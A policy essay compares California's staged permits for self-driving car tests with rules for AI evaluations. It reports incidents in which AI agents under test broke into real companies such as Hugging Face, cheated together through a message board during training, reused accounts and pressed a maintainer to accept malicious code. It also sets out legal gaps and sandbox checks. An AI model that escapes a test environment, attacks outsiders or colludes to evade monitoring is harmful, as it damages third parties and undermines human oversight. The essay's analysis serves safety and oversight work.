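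The Commission's legal reasoning has changed during the inquiries. In September, it told MLex that using a model internally, including in tests like those OpenAI and Anthropic ran, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of placing on the market, which requires a company to make the model available on the EU market. The Act's separate term "putting into service" does cover a company's own use, but only the use of an AI system, not a model alone, in the EU for its intended purpose.

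By October, an anonymous Commission official had given Euronews a different argument. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but added that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the incident had affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compared it to a virus escaping a laboratory. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when it escapes a test.

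The official's argument matches most people's sense of what went wrong, but it has little support in Article 2(8), which depends on whether a company has released a model, not on whom the model harms. The argument would also make legality depend on luck, because two companies could contain a test equally badly and only the one whose agent happened to reach a business with European customers would be answerable.

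According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in December that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is the Commission's best argument, because it addresses what the company did before the agents escaped. But acting on it would come close to enforcing the Act in the testing phase, which the official had said the Commission would not do.

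Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing incidents case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act should be enough to regulate frontier models, but that legislators would need to update it if the exclusion proves broad. Scannell's reading is stronger for a company that tests only unreleased models. OpenAI is easier to pursue because its evaluation included a public product and its monitoring had failed to stop the same agents in June.

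If the Commission wins the argument about scope, it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web reports that the Commission can also demand to evaluate a model before its release in the EU and restrict access to the market. Scannell disputes the power to restrict access and told MLex that fines are the most the AI Office can do.

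On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. When Stanciuc's article appeared on 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or found that either company had broken the law.

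### What SB 53 and its successors cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties.

SB 53 has no general exclusion for testing and expressly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments it makes of those risks. An evaluation on the company's own computers is arguably internal use, so California has a better basis than the EU for asking how a company tests an unreleased model.

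Under California's law, the company writes the framework, and the law sets no standard for sandboxes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California trusts companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims. This approach can show that a company broke its own rules for testing, but the state has much less to enforce if those rules were too weak.

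The duty to report incidents does not close the gap. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach arguably did not trigger it. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm to people or property on a scale that the breach did not reach. The fourth involves a model that deceives its own developer to escape control or monitoring, "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

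Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI could not easily rely on the exception for evaluations, because ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. They think it would be harder to prove deception, and hardest to show that the incident revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Their article appeared before outside investigators had examined the agents' transcripts, which gave mixed evidence on deception.

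New York has passed the RAISE Act and Illinois has passed SB 315, both modeled on California's law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes their requirements as stronger than California's. But Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so the New York and Illinois laws have the same weakness as California's for a break-in during testing.

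Arnold and Llerena also criticise some state laws for limiting how a state can share what it learns about a company's internal use of AI. An assessment of an unreleased model's hacking ability could be important to national security, but it would be of little use if it were held by an Illinois state agency that could not pass it on. They want companies to report periodically on their most capable non-public models, whether or not an incident has occurred.

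Older laws may apply where these AI laws do not. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Bot Mutiny also relays an Axios report that in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such cases could impose costs on a careless tester, but only after harm has occurred.

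### Proposals to start earlier

OpenAI asked California on 21 August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, having opposed the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law in 2024. It wanted developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company defined these as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and put that organisation's confidential information at risk. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

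A rule that includes training is better than one confined to evaluations, because OpenAI's agents first built their message board during training. The definition of a serious incident would cover the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions by Anthropic's models into company databases. It might not cover the agent in AISI's test that pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code, because the agent sought a person's approval and the project's code was already public.

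In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer also proposed that a developer give a victim prompt written notice when its model breaks through the victim's security during development or evaluation and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or data. Hugging Face, which had to work out for itself what was attacking it, would have benefited from such a rule only if OpenAI had noticed the attack, so the monitoring requirement is the more important half of the proposal.

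Neither part would require a developer to seek approval for a test. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with SB 53, still welcomed the request. According to The Next Web, he wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to policymakers, and that it helps that OpenAI is saying so.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico doubted that the changes could pass in time. On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four other California bills that had passed the legislature and awaited Newsom's decision. Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, concerned independent assessors and AI auditors. As OpenAI described them, none of the four would have extended SB 53's monitoring duties to training and evaluation.

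A federal law could replace much of this. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on a draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. The draft would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

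The power to block a release would not have prevented any of the summer's break-ins, which happened during evaluations. It could lead to more risky testing, because the government would want evidence about a model's most dangerous abilities before deciding. The duty of care might apply to how a company tests, depending on its wording. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could remove California's rules on internal use without replacing them with anything comparable. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

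California legislators have proposed the Assure Act, which would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). It was still a bill when PYMNTS reported it on 8 December. Auditors with access to evaluations could have asked in June why OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages. Whether they could have stopped the run would depend on the powers they were given.

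## Test permits and the stages before approval

Under most of these AI laws and proposals, a developer could still start a test without a permit. California has required companies to get a permit before testing self-driving cars on public roads since 2014. The first permits dealt mainly with insurance and drivers. Since April 2026, companies must also explain why they believe their system is safe, and must drive a minimum number of test miles before applying for the next stage.

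### From the 2012 statute to the 2026 rules

The DMV's first rules, in 2014, implemented SB 1298, the 2012 statute that opened public roads to testing. Autoblog (2014) reported that a company had to register each car and driver with the state, send its drivers on a defensive driving course and carry $5 million in insurance. A renewable one-year permit for 10 cars and 20 drivers cost $150.

When the DMV added driverless testing and deployment in 2018, it relied heavily on companies' own assurances. Before deployment, a company had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe for public roads (PropertyCasualty360, 2018). The California State Assembly notes that the 2018 rules did not require companies to progress from one permit to the next.

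The rules that California's DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 let companies test trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which the 2018 rules had excluded. Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck permits in August, days after the Teamsters, a labour union, sued to have the rules repealed, as Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. According to Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog, leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

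### Applying to test with a safety driver

An application now costs $3,600 and covers up to 10 vehicles and 20 safety drivers, with $50 for each further batch of that size. The company must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages, an amount unchanged since 2014. It can do this with an insurance policy, a surety bond (another firm's promise to pay if the company does not) or a certificate of self-insurance. An insurer has a reason to examine how the company tests because it might have to pay, and a company that insures itself avoids that scrutiny.

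The company gives the DMV the name of every safety driver. Under the California DMV rules, each must have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. Drivers convicted of drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years are ineligible. The training must include time behind the wheel with an experienced driver and practice in recovering from dangerous situations. The company must also match a driver's experience to the maturity of the technology, so that a novice does not supervise an unproven system. These conditions do not ensure that a qualified driver will still be paying attention after several uneventful hours.

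A company that wants to remove the driver must describe its operational design domain in more detail. It must tell the DMV which weather, traffic and road conditions the car cannot handle reliably, and how the car will safely stop driving itself if it meets them. It must also give local authorities written notice of the roads, hours, start date and number of vehicles. Before deployment, it must certify that it designed the cars so they cannot drive themselves outside the areas it has disclosed.

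California's DMV has ten business days to tell an applicant whether the paperwork is complete, but no deadline for then reviewing the substance. The DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that applications vary too much for a fixed timetable. This is harder on companies than the EU's 30-day rule for real-world tests, because they cannot plan around a date, but the DMV's silence never counts as approval.

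The DMV must approve any application that is sufficient and meets every requirement. Inside Global Tech points out that the DMV decides what counts as sufficient. The permit lasts two years, and the company must apply to renew it at least 60 days before it expires.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Since April 2026, every applicant has had to describe one, even if it only wants to test with a safety driver. The argument must cover five areas. Functional safety deals with faults, such as a failed sensor. Safety of the intended function deals with dangerous behavior by a system that has no fault, for example because its designers did not foresee an unusual junction. The other three are cybersecurity, operational safety and AI safety, by which the DMV means risks specific to machine learning.

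The DMV lists 14 elements that the description must cover, ten of which apply to tests with a safety driver. The elements include how the company tests the system, maintains the fleet and plans to investigate incidents. A company can omit an element that does not apply, but must justify doing so. The DMV may bring in outside experts to help assess the case, under contracts that protect the company's confidential information.

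The California DMV does not require companies to hand over all their evidence. It asks for a description of how the evidence supports the case because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". A reviewer can spot a missing step in such a description but would struggle to spot a badly run experiment.

The DMV also dropped a proposal that would have required companies to send a revised description within ten business days of any material change. Commenters had objected that nobody could tell which changes were material. A company now provides a description when it submits an application or when the DMV asks for one, so the description on file can be out of date for the system on the road.

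This is still much more than the federal government asks for. Inside Global Tech explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has encouraged companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments for nearly a decade. NHTSA does not approve or comment on them, and companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products. A California company has more reason to be specific, because the DMV can refuse the permit.

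### The mileage gates

The table below shows how many miles a company must drive before applying for each permit and, according to the California State Assembly, how many companies had reached each stage by June 2026.

| Stage | Light vehicles | Trucks over 10,000 pounds | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | No minimum on public roads | No minimum on public roads | 36 |
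| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver | 6 had received a permit |
| Driverless deployment | A further 50,000 miles without a driver | A further 500,000 miles without a driver | 1 or 2 |

Vehicles built for low speeds need only 10,000 miles at each stage. A company that already has a driverless test permit and wants to change the permit's terms must drive 25,000 more miles with a safety driver, or 250,000 for trucks. Inside Global Tech lists seven kinds of change that require this, including changes to the level of automation and to the days on which the vehicles operate.

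The DMV took the 50,000-mile figure from the records of companies that had already won driverless permits, so the requirement mostly formalizes past practice. The figure is also small compared with the more than 9 million test miles that permit holders together logged in a year, nearly half of them without a driver. The requirements can't explain why so few companies reach the later stages, because this was already true long before they existed. CollisionWeek (2021) reported 55 permits for testing with a driver and six for testing without one in February 2021.

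For trucks, up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required at each gate can come from other states if the company supplies the same reports that California requires for its own roads. Those miles must be driven in the intended operational design domain or a comparable one. The DMV considers two domains comparable if they are similar enough in road type, speed, climate, signs and markings for driving in one to show how the vehicle would perform in the other.

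Cars and other light vehicles get no such credit. A company can submit its record from another state as supporting evidence, but it must drive all 50,000 miles in California. The DMV's explanation is that cars will use complicated city streets, such as San Francisco's, while trucks mostly use freeways. The distinction is sensible, but practical considerations probably mattered too. Truck companies had spent years testing in other states because California did not allow them to test there.

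### Lighter and different schemes elsewhere

Carrier Atlas, a trucking site, describes California's rules as more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states that have welcomed testing.

Arizona took the lighter approach early. In 2015, Governor Doug Ducey issued an executive order telling state agencies to support testing of self-driving vehicles. A second order, in March 2018, required companies using cars with nobody inside to give the state a written statement that the car met federal safety standards or had an exemption, could obey traffic law, and could bring itself to a safe stop if the system failed. Companies did not need an official's approval before they began.

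Later that month, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Ducey suspended the company's testing, which the state had not examined in advance. The legislature wrote the substance of the orders into statute in 2021, so Arizona's approach no longer depends on who is governor.

Lighter rules attract companies. California had lost considerable ground in self-driving trucks to Texas and Arizona, according to *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026). It is less clear whether lighter rules lead to more deaths. The California State Assembly says companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California to NHTSA since 2021, compared with 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. These counts don't show which state has the safer tests, because they don't account for the miles driven in each.

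The UK has no general permit for trials of self-driving vehicles. Its code of practice, first published in 2015, explains how a company can test on any public road under existing law. The company needs a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or safety operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready to take control. The code also recommends writing a safety case and publishing a short version. The code is not legally binding, and no regulator has to read the safety case before the trial starts.

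Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with the next stage. It creates a system for authorising vehicles that can drive themselves as safely as a careful and competent human driver. It also creates passenger-service permits, which can cover trials. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The code remains the guide for ordinary trials with a safety operator.

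Germany requires a permit to test automated vehicles. Under a 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act, still in force, the Federal Motor Transport Authority issues the permits and can attach conditions. Someone must monitor the vehicle throughout the test. For regular driverless operation, the federal authority approves the vehicle, and state authorities separately approve the area where it will drive. China also issues test permits. Volkswagen received one in the city of Hefei in October 2026 for cars that drive themselves but can prompt a person to take over, according to Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

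Germany approves the vehicle and the place separately. A similar system for AI evaluations, with separate approvals for the model and the test environment, would suit them better than a single approval of the model, because the mistake behind Anthropic's incidents was in Irregular's test environment.

### What a mileage gate proves

A car can complete 50,000 miles without a crash because it is safe or because it was lucky. An unsafe car's chance of doing so depends on its true crash rate.

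If a car has a probability p of crashing in any one mile, and the outcome of one mile does not change the odds in another, its probability of driving n miles without a crash is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−pn), which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. If the true crash rate were higher than that, the car would have had less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a crash. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate, and call this the rule of three.

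| Miles without an event | Rates that the record rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (one gate, light vehicles) | More than one per 16,700 miles |
| 500,000 (one gate, trucks) | More than one per 167,000 miles |
| 275 million | More than one per 92 million miles |

The last row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation. The paper calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier than human drivers, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 5,500 times the test mileage California requires for light vehicles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5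 years to cover 275 million miles.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure, but a 50,000-mile requirement is also too short to measure the rate of ordinary crashes. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for human drivers at about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a reported crash. Miles driven with a safety driver are even weaker evidence of how safe the car would be alone, because a good driver prevents some of the crashes the car would otherwise have had.

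California does not require the 50,000 miles to be free of incidents. A company must report its crashes, system failures and hard braking, and the DMV weighs them along with the safety case. One crash in 50,000 miles would raise the 95% upper bound on the crash rate to about one per 10,500 miles, but would not automatically block the application. The DMV describes the mileage requirements as evidence that a company has enough experience to apply, and says it will not rely on them alone. That description is fair, because 50,000 miles give a company a 95% chance of encountering a problem that occurs at least once every 16,700 miles on average, which is enough to reveal that a car regularly mishandles a common kind of junction.

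Real miles are not independent either. Driving the same easy route a thousand times shows little about how a car will perform in the rest of the city, so California requires testing throughout the operational design domain. The rule is weaker on software. It counts miles driven under a valid permit regardless of software version, so a company could qualify largely on the record of software it no longer uses.

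Even a very high mileage can leave out unusual situations. The California State Assembly reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than 1,200 times the distance required at one stage of the permit process. The DMV still banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways*).

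### Counting evaluation runs

The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations, with runs in place of miles. Anthropic's first search found six runs out of 141,006 in which a model broke into an outside organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester would need about 70,000 runs, three times 23,500, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in.

That figure would be an uncertain quota because it depends on a rate that nobody knows well. Even if the runs had been independent, six events would be consistent with a true rate from about one in 11,000 to one in 64,000. Anthropic later found a seventh run that its search had missed.

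A larger problem is that the runs were not independent. All six took place in Irregular's environments with the same setup error. In four of them the same model attacked the same company, so those four are closer to one repeated accident than to four separate pieces of evidence. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs lowers the rate to one in 47,000 and doubles the quota to about 141,000.

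For example, suppose that one test environment in 100 has a faulty internet connection, and that every run in a faulty environment ends in a break-in. One run in 100 then goes wrong, so the rule of three suggests 300 runs. If the tester spreads them over 300 environments, the chance of finding a faulty one is 95%, but if the tester does them all in one environment, the chance is 1%, the same as with one run.

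Agents can also influence one another, which cars on separate streets seldom do. OpenAI's agents cheated together through their message board, and some of AISI's agents reused accounts left by earlier agents. One bad run made others more likely, so counting runs overstated the amount of independent evidence.

AISI's results also show that the rate from one evaluation is a poor guide to the rate in another. At Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500, there would have been about a 0.5% chance that any of AISI's 122 runs included an unsanctioned action against outsiders, but ten did. The two rates measure different things, because the evaluations differed in their tasks, their internet access and the range of misconduct they counted. A regulator who set a single quota for all evaluations would ignore most of what determines the risk.

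But a few runs can reveal a lot when bad behaviour is common. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs for AISI. If each run had independently carried that risk, a first batch of 13 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such case. AISI could have run that batch under close supervision before starting the rest. The best argument for borrowing California's stages is that a tester can learn about frequent failures while few agents are running and someone is watching each of them.

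A quota of test runs is a poor tool for catching rare failures. Requiring a minimum number of separately built environments and different kinds of task would be more useful, much as California requires autonomous vehicles to drive test miles throughout their operational design domain. The tester would also have to start again after a significant change to the model, its tools or its safeguards. Otherwise a developer could meet the requirement with an older and less capable model.

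### What a safety case can add

A safety case can address failures that are too rare to measure by counting, because it explains why they should not happen. For Anthropic's evaluations, the central claim would have been that the model could not reach the internet. The obvious way to test this is to try to connect from inside the sandbox before the first run. The connection was live in the environments where the incidents happened, so one attempt in each could have exposed an error that went unnoticed for months.

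Anthropic and Irregular each failed to check, and requiring a written safety case would not have guaranteed that they would. But a reviewer who asked for the evidence behind the claim would have had a good chance of discovering there was none. California's reviewers see only a description of the evidence. For a sandbox, they could reasonably ask for the connection test result itself, which is short and easy to understand.

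OpenAI's incident would have been harder to prevent with a safety case. Before May 2026, the company could have argued in good faith that its agents could use the internal software service only to download software, and a reviewer might well have accepted that. The agents' behavior during training then showed that the argument was wrong. A period of supervised testing improves a safety case mainly by exposing errors like this one.

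The correction helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff noticed the misuse weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but later evaluations still depended on the same service. California's rules would be weak here, because the DMV dropped the duty to report material changes to a safety case. Companies had reasonably complained that "material" was too vague for a car with thousands of components. A material change is easier to define for a sandbox. A tester should have to revise its safety case, and stop relying on the old one, as soon as an agent gets through a barrier that the case describes as closed.

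## Limits on tests run on public roads and networks

A safety case can be wrong, so regulators also limit how much harm a test can do. They restrict where and when a company tests and how many vehicles it uses, and they give people nearby a quick way to reach someone who can intervene. California wrote many of its current limits after driverless cars repeatedly got in the way of San Francisco's fire engines.

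### Blocked streets in San Francisco

In 2022 and 2023, Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, ran cars in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. The cars sometimes stopped in traffic until remote staff or a retrieval team got them moving. In *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the City and County of San Francisco counts 92 unplanned stops that people reported between 29 May and 31 December 2022. From June 2022 to June 2023, the city logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds, with a steep rise after March 2023.

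By August 2023, fire department staff had filed 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with their work. Cars had blocked fire stations, delayed engines on their way to emergencies and driven into emergency scenes. One ran over a hose in use at a fire. Driving over a full hose can burst it and cut off the water, and a car that catches an empty hose can drag it and sweep firefighters off their feet.

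Nobody outside the companies knew how often their driverless cars stopped unexpectedly. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) criticizes the companies for not disclosing the number and calls the city's own count "likely a fraction" of the total. At a hearing that August, Cruise said it had sent someone to retrieve a car 177 times, and that each retrieval took 14 minutes on average. That count left out every stop that Cruise's staff resolved remotely.

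Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, described stalled robotaxis as a 15-minute traffic delay to be weighed against a large public benefit. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, had pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute. Vogt's comparison is fair for most stops, which only delay ordinary drivers, but a few stops do most of the harm. A stalled robotaxi can block an ambulance, and the person waiting for that ambulance may never have ridden in a robotaxi.

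San Francisco had little power to act because the California DMV decides whether a company may test or deploy self-driving cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. The city asked the commission to measure each company's performance and let its fleet grow in steps. In August 2023, the commission instead allowed Cruise to expand its paid service with no limit on area, hours or fleet size. On 17 August, a Cruise car failed to give way to a fire department vehicle that had its lights and sirens on, and the two collided.

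The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet until the DMV had finished investigating and Cruise had taken corrective action, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*. KQED reported that Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

The DMV had to ask because, as the California State Assembly explains, its only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. Cruise had good reason to agree, since it might have lost the use of its whole fleet by refusing. In October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV immediately suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and deployment (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

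A regulator that can only shut a company down will probably hesitate to act on smaller problems. By the Assembly's count, the DMV had taken action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.AI. Pony.AI lost its permit after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, and regained it in late 2022 on condition that a safety driver sat in the car. If the DMV had been able to impose that condition directly, it might have let Pony.AI keep testing with a driver while the company fixed the fault.

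### Restrictions short of suspension

Since April 2026, the California DMV rules have allowed the agency to order a company to run fewer vehicles in an area, keep them off certain types of road, stop operating in certain weather, shorten its hours or put a test driver back in the car. The DMV can impose other restrictions too, and the California DMV press release also lists limits on speed. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

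Before suspending or revoking a testing permit, the DMV normally gives 15 days' written notice. It can act immediately against an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a condition with a substantial likelihood of causing a severe injury, or making one worse, before the DMV can finish investigating. A stalled car that holds up an ambulance plausibly meets that definition. The company can demand a hearing, but the restriction stays in force until the company has explained its remedy.

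An AI regulator could use similar powers, but it would need a broader definition of an emergency. Because stolen data is not a severe injury, a regulator that had copied California's wording would have struggled to justify an immediate order against OpenAI's evaluation, even when agents were already inside Hugging Face's servers.

### Trucks and experimental aircraft

Some of California's limits apply from the start, even if a company has done nothing wrong. A driverless truck weighing more than 10,000 pounds must keep to routes that are legal for its size and weight. It may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, unless they lie on a direct route between places such as depots, shippers' facilities and fuel stations. The California DMV cites the complexity of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres as the reason for this limit.

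The DMV had also proposed that companies submit a list of every route and local road their trucks would use, but dropped this after companies objected that the list would be a burden to maintain as they grew. It therefore relies on its definition of a direct route, the safety case and incident reports to determine whether trucks are staying where they should. Under the rules, if police close a road, remote staff can reroute a truck for safety, but not merely to keep a delivery on schedule. They also cannot rely only on an ordinary map application, because it does not show which roads a large truck may legally use.

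The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits on where tests can take place. A company that wants to test a new unmanned aircraft can apply for an experimental certificate, to which the FAA attaches written operating limitations. These typically specify the airspace the aircraft must stay in, the conditions it may fly in, who must watch it, and what it must do if it loses its radio link to the pilot. Federal rules also confine flight tests to open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. In general, the aircraft may not leave its assigned area until the operator has shown that it is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics.

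California lets a company test a car among pedestrians from its first day on public roads and relies on a safety driver to protect them, whereas the FAA starts test flights over areas with few people. The FAA's approach is the better model for AI evaluations, because building a network with no real users costs a tester far less than an empty city would cost a car company.

### Emergency zones and a staffed phone line

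San Francisco had asked for a faster way to keep driverless cars out of emergency scenes, and in 2024 the state legislature passed AB 1777 to provide one. The DMV's 2026 rules put it into practice. A police officer, firefighter or dispatcher can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies a place by its address, junction or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

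The order must be given within two minutes, but the street may take longer to clear. An earlier draft defined the zone more strictly, but the DMV changed the wording after commenters objected that it went beyond AB 1777. In its press release, the DMV nevertheless says that cars inside a zone must leave and others may not enter, and warns that violations can lead to restrictions or suspension.

A company that applies for a light-vehicle permit from July 2026 must meet these duties and also run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. It must staff the line whenever its cars are on public roads and answer calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation, and the company's remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it or move it as the official directs. The car also needs a two-way voice link that lets someone beside it reach the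 same staff within 30 seconds.

The voice link matters because firefighters do not usually carry phones at an emergency. Darius Luttropp, a deputy fire chief, told the 2023 hearing that the companies relied on firefighters and dispatchers to call them, whereas a human driver responds to a shout or a wave. The new rules shorten the wait, but a firefighter still has to stop work to talk over the link.

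### The December 2025 blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets.

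San Francisco County's transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve Waymo's cars manually at least 63 times. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that at a hearing in March, a city supervisor showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

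Waymo was operating these cars under a deployment permit, not testing them, and had driven tens of millions of miles in the state, so neither a longer test phase nor a limit on test fleets would have prevented the disruption. The blackout illustrates a correlated failure, in which one cause affects many vehicles at once.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a blackout. The cars occasionally send remote staff a request to confirm their choice. These requests normally arrive a few at a time, but during the blackout many arrived at once, and cars stood in the road until staff replied.

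Suppose that 50 remote staff each handle one request a minute, and that a blackout causes cars to send 100 requests a minute. The queue grows by 50 a minute, so after half an hour 1,500 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait 30 minutes. With half as many cars, there would be 50 requests a minute, and the staff could just keep up. Halving the fleet would therefore nearly eliminate the delay, which is a good argument for tying the size of a fleet to the number of people supporting it.

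Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, observed that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. It warned that this may be difficult if a company treats each car as independent. Thousands of uneventful test trips by single cars likewise do not show what happens when every car needs help at once.

Companies can test directly how robotaxis handle emergencies such as power failures. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre as saying that a power failure is "not an edge case" in California. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on autonomous vehicle safety, suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. He also said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts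 Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could be worse than a power failure because it might cut the communication links that let remote staff help the cars.

The 2026 rules would have helped only partly. A phone line that staff answer within 30 seconds would have spared the dispatcher 53 minutes on hold. An order to leave an area would have been less useful, because many of the cars were stuck waiting for instructions from staff.

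### Limits for an evaluation

Most limits on test vehicles have a reasonable counterpart for AI evaluations that could reach real systems. The table pairs them and shows how an inspector could check each one.

| Limit on vehicles | Counterpart for an evaluation | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted roads and areas | A list of systems that the agents may attack | Compare the addresses that the network allows with the owners' written permission |
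| Testing under controlled conditions first | Network isolation that the tester has verified | Try to connect to the outside from each environment |
| Fleet size | A cap on the number of agents running at once | Count the active sandboxes |
| Hours of operation | Runs only while qualified staff are on duty | Compare the run logs with the staff rota |
| Emergency exclusion zones | A duty to cut the connection after a credible report from outside | Send a test report and time the response |
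| 30-second phone line | A staffed contact for affected organisations | Call it without warning |

Professional security testers work from a written agreement with the client that lists the systems they may attack, and everything else is off limits. Anthropic's prompts in the incidents of 2026 set no such boundary. Anthropic wrote that the model would probably never have accessed the internet if its prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. It also noted that cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so a model cannot conclude that a target is outside the exercise just because it looks real.

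Written instructions are worth adding because they take almost no effort. But the tester should also block every network connection to an address that is not on the list of permitted addresses. Anthropic's later experiments strongly support this, since its models often continued when the evidence showed that a target was real.

Testers can also choose safer web addresses than the one that led Claude Opus 4.7 to a real company. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test", which nobody can register for a public website. If the fictional company had used one, no real company could have had the same address.

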